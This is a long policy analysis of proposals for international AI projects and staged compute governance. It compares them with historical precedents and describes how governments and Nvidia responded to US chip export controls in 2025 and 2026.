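Belfield considers several voting systems, including consensus and one vote per state, and expects the United States to reject them because they could produce deadlock or let other members outvote it. Allies could raise objections and, as a last resort, leave. They would have some bargaining power before joining, since the project would need Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. They could threaten to build a rival without the United States, though Belfield doubts that Japan, South Korea or Taiwan would risk losing American military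 protection for it.

Forethought's proposal would give the allies formal votes. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. All countries that keep to the rules would share another 10 per cent, and new investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. The United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to give it, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

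If every share carried a vote, the United States would need almost all the other founders to reach two-thirds, since 52 + 15 = 67 per cent. But companies and individuals can buy shares without getting votes. If they bought the whole 23 per cent and officials counted only voting shares, the American share would be

52 ÷ (100 − 23) ≈ 67.5 per cent

The United States would then have a two-thirds majority by itself. Only the second condition, that six of the nine founders agree, would restrain it, since it would need the support of five others. The main proposal includes this condition, but the draft treaty in the appendix omits it, so an ally negotiating such a treaty would need to insist on it.

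Forethought adds two physical safeguards in case the United States tried to take over the project. Leaders of all the founding states would have access to kill switches in the data centres. Each founding state would also hold one part of the encrypted model, and nobody could decrypt the whole model unless two-thirds of the founding states agreed. The proposal does not specify whether one state could use a kill switch alone. If it could, each of the nine would have a veto.

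### What states gave up in earlier projects

Supporters of joint AI development often cite successful international projects. Most of these projects are good evidence that states can share costs or accept inspection, but weak evidence that states will hand over control of a powerful technology.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the most popular model. Twelve European states founded it in 1954. Members pay according to their national income, and each has one vote in the council. They share the cost of particle accelerators, and none of them gave up the right to build its own. Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN because it has exclusive control of the Large Hadron Collider, but it has that control because such a machine is so expensive, not because others are forbidden to build one. Belfield adds that particle physics has little military use, so rivals can cooperate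 on it much more easily than on AI. He still thinks AI projects could copy CERN's gradual growth, in which members decided on each larger machine separately.

Intelsat comes closer to a transfer of control. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964 to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that under the founding agreements, members gave up the option of setting up rival regional systems. The United States had the technology and the money to act alone, but wanted a Cold War success that other countries would feel part of.

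The early terms favoured the Americans in return for speed. They began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and were guaranteed at least 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5 per cent from other members, so some Europeans had to agree. For certain decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them.

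The arrangement worked well at first. Intelsat launched a satellite in 1965, reached every inhabited region by 1969 and kept a near-monopoly for more than a decade. But the Europeans had accepted it largely because they could not yet build a rival. Renegotiated terms that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent and created a procedure for separate systems. The Soviet Union had started its own system in 1971, and armed forces had always had theirs. Competition grew until Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Its history suggests that a temporary joint monopoly can work if the other members are far behind the leader. It is less encouraging for an AI project that has to hold back capable rivals or keep military uses under joint control.

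The International Atomic Energy Agency relies on inspection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states promise not to make nuclear weapons and let the agency check their nuclear material, but they keep their reactors and uranium. The five recognised nuclear powers also keep their bombs. President Eisenhower originally suggested a much stronger body, an international bank that would hold nuclear material itself, but governments created the agency instead, as Belfield recounts.

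Only the Baruch Plan asked states to hand over control completely. In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed that a United Nations authority should own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining. No country could have vetoed punishment for a violation. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first and refused to give up its veto. The plan won a majority in the UN's atomic energy commission that December and then failed in the Security Council.

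MAGIC most closely resembles the Baruch Plan and has the same timing problem. The leading country has to give up its advantage and the others have to stop trying to catch up, but each side would prefer the other to go first. Hausenloy and colleagues hope that the United States and a few other countries would start with national bans and turn them into a treaty. They also cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It shows that states can ban a profitable technology, but manufacturers had substitutes for most uses of those chemicals, and nobody has yet offered a safe substitute for the most powerful AI models.

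Belfield and Forethought avoid Baruch's problem by leaving the United States in charge. Belfield prefers to compare such a project to the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies who helped pay for it in return for contracts and early access. The United States kept first access to the aircraft's advanced capabilities. This is a realistic model for an American-led project, but it makes the allies more like favoured customers than partners who share control.

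### Would one developer be safer?

A single project would concentrate power more than the AI industry does now. Belfield accepts this, estimating that the partnership might reduce the number of leading Western projects from about four to one. But he argues that rising costs are already driving out other developers, and that several democracies would debate the project in public and notice abuses. Forethought argues that coalition members would demand safeguards because each fears domination by the others.

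These replies are stronger for a project with real joint controls. In Belfield's version, allies can withdraw their money, but this would do little to stop the United States from misusing a finished model in an American data centre under American guard. Forethought's kill switches and divided models address that case directly, but they depend on hardware that engineers would still have to build and secure, and Forethought proposes dividing models only if it is technically feasible. A kill switch would also let an ally stop the system but not use it.

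International projects are often slow. The EU announced its gigafactories in February 2025 and expected to choose the sites by the end of that year, but now expects to choose them in 2027. The F-35 is also notorious for delays and overspending. Forethought would keep the founding group small and leave the technical work to companies, as Intelsat did. Intelsat's first launch came about a year after its founding agreement. Under the MAGIC proposal, slowness is acceptable and even desirable, because the ban would remove the competitors.

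Both replies have a weakness. MAGIC could fall behind a secret project that evades the ban and takes fewer precautions. The larger training runs Forethought describes would make AI advance faster, at least at first. Forethought accepts this because a long lead would let a project pause at a dangerous moment, but members would have to be willing to pause after spending enormous sums. A single project might also overlook good ideas. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative to one site.

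That network would be harder to protect than a single site, which would be an extremely valuable target for thieves but would leave guards only one place to defend. Belfield argues that governments could protect such a site better than companies protect their models today. He cites a five-level security scale from RAND, on which no AI company had reached the third level in 2024. Protection against the most capable states needs the fourth or fifth. It would involve windowless offices, intrusive background checks and limits on foreign travel, which many AI researchers would dislike.

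The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is a poor example of secrecy because the Soviet Union had several spies inside it. Hausenloy and colleagues find it reassuring because the United States kept its purpose secret although some 130,000 people worked on it. Belfield names the physicist Klaus Fuchs as the spy people worry about when they discuss sharing secrets with allies. Fuchs was a British citizen, but Belfield points out that many of the other spies were American, so excluding allies would not have solved the problem.

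Dividing an encrypted model between nine states, as Forethought suggests, would protect stored copies. A model in use is harder to protect, because the chips that run it normally need all of it in readable form. Half of those chips would be outside the United States to protect allies from American domination, but this would also give foreign spies more buildings to attack.

States outside the project would have little influence over a technology that could transform their economies. Forethought calls the small founding group unjust to most of the world's population but defends it as the only version that may be feasible. Countries that agreed not to train the largest models could use the project's models, trade in AI products and receive a share of the profits. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. The project would reserve 10 per cent of its equity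 for them, but each country's share would be small. Half would be split equally between countries and half by population, so if every country qualified, India would receive about 0.9 per cent of the total equity. A country needs more than 1 per cent of the investment for a seat on the board.

Countries that refused these terms would lose all AI-related trade. A small country would probably give in, but China might respond by building its own chips faster, stealing the models or threatening the data centres. Belfield's partnership excludes China because he considers the risk of theft unacceptable. He argues that China would still have less to fear from a joint project than from a purely American one, since the United States could hardly plan a surprise attack without its allies noticing. The partnership could also show Chinese officials edited safety tests and tell them when large training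 runs were due. This might reassure the Chinese government if it trusted the allies to restrain the United States, but it could just as reasonably see the partnership as a bloc of American allies that had agreed to keep the best chips from China permanently.

MAGIC would admit China. To limit the security risk, Hausenloy and colleagues would let any state join the ban but give only carefully selected scientists access to the research. China would then have to stop its own largest projects while a selection committee decided which Chinese researchers could see the work that replaced those projects.

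## Plans that centralise control in stages

No international body has the registers, export controls and inspectors that a scheme like MAGIC would depend on, so most plans for international control build them up in stages. The order depends largely on what each measure needs. An auditor cannot tell that 50 chips are missing from a data centre without a record of how many it received. A signal-delay check shows roughly where a chip is, but the checker also has to know where it should be. Countries that want to withhold chips from rule-breakers need to know who is breaking the rules and whether chips are still reaching them through a third country.

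Working in stages can also build trust. A government that would refuse foreign inspectors today might agree to exchange sales figures, and a few years of honest figures would make inspections easier to accept. But governments can stop after any stage, and if most of the protection comes from the last one, they may do years of work for little benefit.

The order of the stages is not fixed. The United States began withholding advanced chips from China in October 2022 without a register, and has since been trying to find out where the chips go.

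### The route to a Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's 2024 paper proposed a Secure Chips Agreement as well as the American-led partnership. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that failed to regulate its largest training runs properly. An International AI Agency would set the standards and check whether states met them. Belfield modelled the agreement on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to states that do not comply with the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957, about a decade before the treaty.

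Belfield's plan begins with a register and a unique identifier for each chip. He thinks reports from six companies would be enough at first: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. All six can easily track their chips. Nvidia or TSMC could block this phase by refusing to report, unless the American or Taiwanese government compelled them. The reports would also miss some resales, because Nvidia could report a sale to a small cloud company but might never learn that the company had resold the chips.

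A chain of custody would close that gap by recording who is responsible for each chip. If a chip went missing, the last recorded holder would be accountable, so every company in the chain would have a reason to check its customers. Auditors would also make random visits to suppliers and data centres in many countries, but any host government could keep them out. Belfield notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control during the Cold War. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against a system for verifying the ban on biological weapons, because it feared losing trade secrets.

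Members would then require security features in new chips, including location checks and limits on links. Belfield also suggests remote enforcement, in which a small co-processor needs regular certificates from an outside party and the chip slows down or stops without them. This phase comes after the audits because engineers need time to develop such features without making the chips much more expensive or less secure. Chip designers could delay it. Nvidia has said that its chips contain no kill switches, and remote enforcement would require it to build something very similar.

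Members would withhold chips from states outside the agency's system only in the last phase. Belfield expects members to want this because they would not tolerate a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers with lax rules. He argues that the threat of withholding chips would remain effective because chips go out of date too quickly for stockpiles to be useful.

The United States could block this phase alone by continuing to license Nvidia's chips to whomever it liked. It could also carry out the phase nearly by itself, because its foreign direct product rule covers chips made in Taiwan. Taiwan could stop TSMC's exports, but would be unlikely to do so against Washington's wishes because it depends on American military protection.

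The agency would develop at the same time. In 2024 ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of government institutes that test AI models. Belfield proposes that these institutes share their results and turn their best methods into common standards at international AI summits. The agency would then check whether companies kept their published promises, try out remote monitoring and eventually inspect data centres. This could take years or decades, as the nuclear agency agreed its model rules for inspections only in the early 1970s.

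Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. He concedes that countries without the chips could resent the arrangement, as many resent the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. But he argues that the agreement would give China a way to regain access, which the 2024 export controls did not.

### What the owner of 5,000 chips would have to do

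Suppose a Thai company owns a data centre with 5,000 H100s and rents them out. At $40,000 each, the chips cost $200 million. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, they would take 585 days to perform 10^26 FLOP, the size at which Belfield would apply extra scrutiny to a training run. The site is therefore too slow to train a leading model in a reasonable time, but it would still be a tempting source of chips for smugglers.

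Once the register opened, Nvidia or its distributor would report the sale. The owner would report any chips it resold and might have to tell its government about the site and its largest rental jobs. This would be modest paperwork for a company that already keeps an inventory.

Under chain of custody, the owner would be accountable for all 5,000 chips. It would have to document every chip it scrapped or sent for repair, and let auditors in. If 50 chips were missing, an auditor who checked 300 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding that some were missing.

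The hardware phase would affect the owner mainly when it bought new chips, because the owner could install location software on its H100s but could not add a co-processor to them. With remote enforcement in the new chips, the owner would have to renew its certificates on time, since a lapse could interrupt its customers' work.

In the last phase, the company could import the next generation of chips if Thailand had joined the system and the agency approved the country's regulation. Inspectors might never visit, because Belfield would confine inspections to the largest clusters. If Thailand had not joined, the company could not import large numbers of new chips, however carefully it had looked after the old ones. Its H100s would keep working, but customers would gradually leave for faster chips elsewhere. The company would therefore have good reason to lobby its government to join, which is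 the intended effect, but also a stronger reason to buy smuggled chips.

### Other sequences

Under the "Compute Pause Button" plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, governments would first decide who may have how much computing power, then enforce those limits, and then verify that companies kept to them. Verification comes last because auditors need a rule to check against. Governments would use the results to improve the rules, then repeat the cycle. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this with taxation, in which a government writes the tax code, has employers withhold tax from wages and audits the accounts afterwards.

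In practice this may not differ much from Belfield's order. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a register and customer checks could start voluntarily, before the law requires them. They cite as a precedent Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid companies in advance to develop COVID-19 vaccines if they met certain targets. But they acknowledge that nearly everyone wanted a vaccine, and they consider voluntary measures too weak in the long run because companies and states could gain so much by ignoring them.

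They set no dates for the stages but estimate how long the technology would take. One of the quickest tools is offline licensing, which might be ready within a year. A regulator would give each chip a computing budget, and the chip would stop or slow severely once it had used this up. The owner would then need a new licence, which could arrive on a physical storage device if the data centre had no internet connection. For the Thai data centre, a budget of 3 × 10^21 FLOP per chip would last about 88 days at 40 per cent of peak speed.

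A version of offline licensing that needs only a firmware update would be easy to introduce, but a well-resourced owner could tamper with it or forge licences. Secure processors would be much harder to defeat, but they need several years of research. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a forecast that AI companies could cross dangerous thresholds in 2027 or 2028. If the forecast is right, governments would still have to rely on the weaker tools when companies crossed those thresholds.

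*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, has three phases. In Phase 0, "Safety", countries would immediately adopt laws and set up institutions to stop anyone from developing AI that people cannot control. If this worked, nobody would build superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1, "Stability", would add international institutions to keep rivalry between states or a rogue developer from undoing these measures. In Phase 2, "Flourishing", researchers would work out how to build powerful AI safely.

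ControlAI's proposed national measures include a licence for cloud companies and data centres that operate above 10^17 FLOP per second. That is only about 100 H100s at their 16-bit speed, and the Thai data centre would have roughly 50 times that capacity. Its owner would have to track its hardware and verify its customers from the start, whereas Belfield would introduce most of these duties gradually.

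Phase 0 can stop superintelligence only if every country able to build it takes part, but the institutions that would hold countries to this come in Phase 1. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, also published by ControlAI, Leahy and Alfour make a related objection to a ban on new data centres in the United States. They argue that developers could still build dangerous AI in other countries or in existing data centres, and that the ban would weaken the United States. By the same reasoning, countries would probably have to start Phases 0 and 1 together.

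Readers on the discussion site LessWrong questioned other parts of *A Narrow Path*. One expected its ban on AI systems improving other AI systems to be either too unpopular to introduce or too weak to be useful. Another pointed out that a cloud company told to shut down a model in an emergency would lose money and might hesitate, but assumed the arrangement was a stopgap until chips had built-in controls.

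| | Belfield | Al Ramiah and colleagues | *A Narrow Path* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Chip identifiers and a register | Rules and limits, perhaps after a voluntary register | National laws and institutions |
| Trigger for the next step | Hardware features wait for the technology; members choose when to restrict supply | No event; enforcement follows rules, and verification follows enforcement | Measures that prevent uncontrolled AI are in place |
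| Final authority | Member states, guided by an international agency | An international body, with enforcement by states | An international oversight system |
| Time allowed | Years or decades | No schedule | 20 years without superintelligence |

None of the three plans specifies an event that would oblige governments to move to the next stage, so any of them could stall after an early one. *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) has at least one such trigger. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and it advocates a temporary pause in frontier AI research by the United States and China, as Semafor reports. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, governments might have to introduce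 tradable quotas or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they couldn't train AI.

Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies and could verify what the others were doing, without a single global regulator. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the equipment for this would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre. On $200 million of chips, that is $200,000 to $2 million. The plan's authors put the chance that it or something like it will happen at 5 to 20 per cent.

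### Which phases exist in December 2026

Parts of all four of Belfield's phases now exist, mostly controlled by the US government and Nvidia. Licence applications to BIS, Nvidia's sales and monitoring data, and Malaysia's planned record of imports could together form the start of a register, but nobody has combined them.

Nvidia's planned inspections and the customer checks in the November rule resemble chain of custody, except that exporters answer to BIS rather than to a group of states. Some hardware features already exist, and the Chip Security Act might lead to more. Remote enforcement by an international body is still only a proposal.

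Belfield puts restriction of supply last, but it is the most developed phase. BIS already makes Thailand's access to chips, for example, depend partly on how the Thai government behaves. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would work similarly, but would test whether Thailand makes its AI developers work safely. BIS mainly tests whether Thailand keeps chips from reaching China, so a country with no AI safety rules could satisfy it.

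The International AI Agency does not exist, and the dialogue that the United States and China agreed in September has not created anything like it.

### Do national controls lead to international ones?

Much of the equipment used for national controls would also serve an international agency. A chip's identifier works the same way whether BIS or an international agency reads it. Belfield argues that stronger export controls preserve the option of using the chip supply to support an international agency later. National records could also feed into a shared system. Malaysia is building its record largely to satisfy the US government, but it could later report the same information to an agency, as states now do with nuclear material.

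Nuclear history is only partly encouraging. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war. The United States had accepted an international agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency, by twelve years after the war, but by then it had lost its monopoly because the Soviet Union and Britain had tested their own bombs. If AI followed the same course, the United States would agree to share control of chips only once other countries could make good ones, and by then a threat to withhold them would achieve much less.

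The Wassenaar Arrangement is a closer precedent, because it coordinates national export controls. Since 1996 its members, now 42 states, have agreed common lists of weapons and of civilian products with military uses. Each state applies the lists through its own laws, and members tell one another about licences they have refused. Al Ramiah and colleagues see this as a possible starting point for chips but say it would have to become much stronger. The arrangement has no inspectors, and China is not a member. After 30 years it is still a group of exporters, so coordination between exporters does not necessarily lead to an authority that can check compliance.

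Some American measures would make a shared authority harder to create. An agreement like Belfield's can influence a country only if the country can earn more chips by behaving better. The AI Overwatch Act's ban on Blackwell sales would prevent China from earning those chips by adopting safety rules, and a president would need Congress's approval to offer them in return for inspections. Supporters of the act could reply that China has no reason to negotiate while it expects to get the chips anyway. That is a fair point, but it assumes that Congress would relax the ban once China made an acceptable offer.

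Controls that exclude China also encourage it to develop its own chips, which would weaken its main incentive to join an agreement later. A coalition of allies may be a more natural outcome. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. Such a coalition could build the register and the audits that Belfield describes and negotiate with China from a stronger position. But members that joined to stay ahead would be reluctant to give up their lead.

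On balance, American controls seem to be making a coalition of suppliers more likely and an authority that includes China less likely. The tools could serve both, but the laws governing them mostly serve the coalition. Even within a coalition, Washington would have to share information that it now keeps to itself. Malaysia was still requesting a list of Nvidia importers in early December, and its request is a modest test of whether Washington will share such information.

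## Resistance from governments and firms

Malaysia asked for that list while promising to follow American rules, and most governments have been similarly cautious in resisting chip controls. Governments and companies object on five grounds. Some governments say that a foreign authority has no right to decide what happens on their territory (sovereignty), or that it treats their companies worse than others (unequal treatment). Companies complain about lost revenue and about having to reveal who their customers are (confidentiality). Both may also suspect the authority of using its power for hidden purposes. Resistance ranges from official protests and slow cooperation to lobbying, retaliation and buying chips elsewhere.

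### China's protests and its leverage

China makes the sovereignty objection most forcefully. On 17 November 2026, the day after BIS announced its rule on rented computing power, the foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" is Beijing's usual term for applying American law to people and companies abroad. The commerce ministry accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to the state-run Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

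The complaint has some force, because when a Malaysian cloud company rents computing power to a Chinese customer, neither party is American and the work happens outside the United States. The US government answers that it may set conditions for supplying the chips because they depend on American technology. American officials also say that export controls are not up for negotiation with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026).

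Neither ministry said what the countermeasures would be. China's best-known option is to restrict exports of critical minerals, because it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and chipmaking machines. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, one day after Washington tightened its chip controls. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. This requirement closely resembled the US foreign direct product rule, which Beijing condemns.

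China suspended both measures for about a year after Trump and Xi met at the end of that month. Rare earths were expected to come up again at the two presidents' summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*. Restricting supply gives China leverage because a shortage of a cheap metal can stop an expensive factory. But each restriction also gives other countries a reason to open their own mines and refineries, so China has an interest in threatening restrictions more often than it imposes them.

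Beijing is also trying to rely less on American chips. Besides discouraging purchases of the H20 and holding back the H200, it banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres in late 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026). The ban guarantees Huawei and other domestic suppliers some customers even when their chips are worse.

Chinese companies are much less keen to give up Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that they have ordered more than 6 million of one Nvidia workstation card that complies with the export rules, at least twice as many as Nvidia could make in 2027. A rack of B300s, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell in China, reportedly sold for $2.8 million there in October, but costs about $600,000 elsewhere. Domestic suppliers still can't meet demand, so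 Beijing's policy must be slowing down its own AI companies. Beijing apparently accepts this for the sake of independence.

Some Chinese companies have instead looked for new places to rent chips. The AI developer Moonshot discussed renting at least 8,000 Blackwell chips from cloud companies in Europe, after the White House said Moonshot had used such chips in Thailand. If the chips were B200s, 8,000 of them would have an aggregate TPP of 288 million, or 24 times the threshold in the November rule. That threshold applies worldwide, so moving from Thailand to Europe would no longer help Moonshot avoid the controls.

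### Europe, Switzerland and India in the middle group

The governments with reason to object to the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 were mainly friendly ones. The rule put ten EU members in the most favoured group and the other 17 in the middle group, which faced national caps. On the day of the announcement, the European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned about the restrictions on some member states. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security threat.

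The caps would have divided the EU's single market. A company could have built a data centre of any size in Germany, but a similar project in Poland would have counted against a national allowance. Both countries are in NATO, so a Polish official could reasonably ask why Poland was treated as riskier.

India was outside the favoured group, unlike the other members of the Quad (the United States, Japan and Australia). In 2024 its government had approved a plan to provide at least 10,000 GPUs for domestic AI developers, which would have used only about a fifth of the cap. Private data-centre companies with larger plans had more to lose from the cap. Switzerland was also in the middle group, while its neighbours France, Germany and Italy were in the favoured one, and it had no bloc to argue its case.

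Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said the rule would keep the best AI technology from adversaries while Washington continued to "broadly share the benefits with partner countries", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). The exception for small orders and the special authorisations for large operators supported her claim and would have reduced the practical harm, but a government that considered itself an ally would still have had to explain to investors why Washington ranked it below its neighbours. Washington withdrew the rule in May 2025, before such governments had to decide how strongly to resist.

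### Why Malaysia said it would comply

Malaysia was the most openly compliant of the five countries that the November 2026 rule singled out. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-centre operators that they "should not operate in Malaysia" if they were not prepared to follow American rules, Malaysiakini reported. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said a week later, "We will comply."

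Malaysia has a lot of investment to protect. It approved investments of RM350.4 billion in the first nine months of 2026, of which data centres and cloud projects made up RM123.5 billion (roughly US$30 billion), or 35 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The article also reports an estimate by the bank CIMB of the curbs' economic effect. In its worst case, data centres would face six months of disruption and developers would postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction, which would lower Malaysia's growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. That would be a small loss for an economy that grew by 5.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2026.

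The United States could respond to a country that tolerates evasion by refusing licences, restricting imports, limiting exports of other kinds of chips, or downgrading the country's status in the export rules, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026). Malaysia has a large electronics industry that sells to American companies, so trade penalties would affect many more people than its data centres employ.

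Much of the data-centre industry also has little to lose from complying. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) reports that contracts to build data centres in Malaysia reached a record RM18.2 billion in 2026. The builders covered by the investment bank Kenanga work mainly for American companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which need no licence under the rule for the five countries. Operators with Chinese customers face most of the risk. Malaysia has secured electricity for a further 12.3 gigawatts of data centres, and Kenanga expects American companies to replace some of the demand lost from Chinese customers.

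Malaysia objects only to the details. Johari said in November that he had seen no documents showing that data-centre tenants had re-exported chips, and that Malaysia could not "simply accuse" anyone. He also wanted the United States to check buyers itself before their chips reached Malaysia. The request is reasonable, since Washington decides who gets a licence, but it would also shift some of the cost and blame away from his ministry.

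### Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but could help American officials carry out checks there, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Any such help would be voluntary and would not oblige Singapore to apply American law. Wong was not very worried about lost trade. Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, but only 1 per cent of the chips were used there, because buyers booked their purchases in Singapore and had the goods sent elsewhere.

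He was more concerned about local companies that use chips in Singapore. The day after the announcement, digital minister Josephine Teo spoke to BIS head Jeffrey Kessler, and they agreed to work on arrangements for "trusted access", according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*.

Teo also complained about how little information Singapore had received from the United States. Singapore began investigating Megaspeed, the data-centre company suspected of diverting chips, in February 2025, but learned only around June that BIS was interested in the same company. It then asked for help tracing Megaspeed's servers but got very little from Supermicro, the American manufacturer it believed was involved. CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* reports that she raised this with American officials but added that law-enforcement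 agencies often have reasons for withholding information. Her complaint resembles Malaysia's, since both governments are expected to find diverted chips but many of the records they need are in the United States.

Indonesia was more defensive at first. Its digital minister, Meutya Hafid, said that the country was nonaligned and that its use of AI chips complied with international law (The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026)). This is probably true, but it does not answer the American position, since a supplier can refuse to sell to a country that has broken no law. Ten days later she announced a common position for all ministries, talks with Washington and stricter checks in data centres. JawaPos' *AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah* (2026) reports that operators should learn who their customers are and what they use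 the computing power for.

The second check goes further than the American rule, which mostly concerns who owns or controls the customer, and companies may resist it to protect confidentiality. Thuntee Sukchotrat, a technology executive in Thailand, warned that Thai regulators would face a major challenge in finding out who really benefits from rented computing power while protecting personal data and business secrets, according to UDN's *美嚴管先進AI晶片出口*.

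The Thai government saw little reason for a dispute. Its commerce minister said the restrictions affected about 0.7 per cent of the country's chip imports. The day after BIS announced the rule, Thailand and the United States signed a joint statement on the main terms of a trade deal. Thai exports to the United States were worth about $70 billion in 2025 and supported around 1.25 million jobs, according to CNA's *Thailand to seek US tariff cut after reaching key terms*. But the 0.7 per cent covers chips of every kind, so it is a poor measure of the risk to data centres. Thailand has about 30 under construction, and its vice-minister for commerce warned that new projects might not be finished without American approval for their chips.

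Brazil did not rule out challenging the restrictions, but its officials acknowledged that American control over chip production gave Washington great influence. The government created a task force to study the effects and stressed that the rule required authorisation for sales but did not prohibit them. Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026) explains that Washington listed Brazil because its data-centre industry was growing quickly and Huawei runs cloud services there, and that it did not accuse Brazil of deliberately diverting chips. A Brazilian company cannot control the industry's growth or Huawei's presence in the country.

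### Who gets an exemption

Companies in the five countries object most to the exemption for recipients with an American parent. Ramkishen Rajan of the National University of Singapore said in The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge* that "two companies in the same building in Singapore could face quite different rules". The Singaporean telecommunications company Singtel needs a licence for new chips even though its AI cloud serves only Singapore, mostly public agencies and researchers. The American data centre operator Digital Realty said it might gain an advantage.

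ABES, an association of about 2,000 Brazilian software and technology companies, made the same complaint. It added that the licences could raise costs for universities and research centres, which do not compete with American cloud companies.

A security argument for the exemption is that BIS can punish a company headquartered in the United States much more easily than one in São Paulo, and that it receives monthly reports on exempt shipments. But BIS could have asked Singtel for the same reports and withdrawn its exemption if they proved false. Exempting only American companies benefits the United States commercially, whether or not that was the aim.

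President Trump made this suspicion harder to dismiss on 20 November, when he threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres overseas. He wanted more of them built at home. The Jakarta Post's editorial *Chip diplomacy* (2026) connects this threat to the chip restrictions and warns that Indonesia could become "collateral damage" in the rivalry with China. A tax would hurt the American projects that Malaysia is counting on and would do nothing to stop diversion.

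The US administration says security comes first. Jacob Helberg, under-secretary of state for economic affairs, said on 1 December that only trusted partners would keep access to American technology, and that the United States looked forward to working with Singapore and Indonesia on secure exports (Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026)). His statement would be more reassuring if the United States published what a country has to do to get off the list.

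### Nvidia's lobbying

Nvidia has campaigned against controls harder than any other company. When the Biden administration announced the Diffusion Rule, Nvidia called it "unprecedented and misguided" and said it would do nothing for American security. Oracle, which runs a large cloud business, had attacked the plan a few days earlier. Its executive vice president Ken Glueck called it the "mother of all regulations", according to Mint's *AI chip curbs trigger rare public fight*.

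In May 2025 Jensen Huang repeated his argument that controls help Chinese suppliers. China already had AI, he said, and the question was whether its market would "run on American platforms". He also had a financial reason to object. Nvidia's H20 sales in China had brought in $4.6 billion that quarter, about 10 per cent of its revenue, before the US government began requiring a licence. The company said it lost another $2.5 billion in sales that quarter and expected to lose $8 billion in the next, according to Capacity Media's *Nvidia flags China restrictions as business threat*.

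Senate Democrats told the Commerce Department in July 2025 that the United States needed export controls to keep its lead in AI computing. Some Republicans also opposed the decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China. Senator John Kennedy called it "a huge mistake". Todd Young, another Republican, was less sure, because blocking an older chip could help Chinese manufacturers (Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025)).

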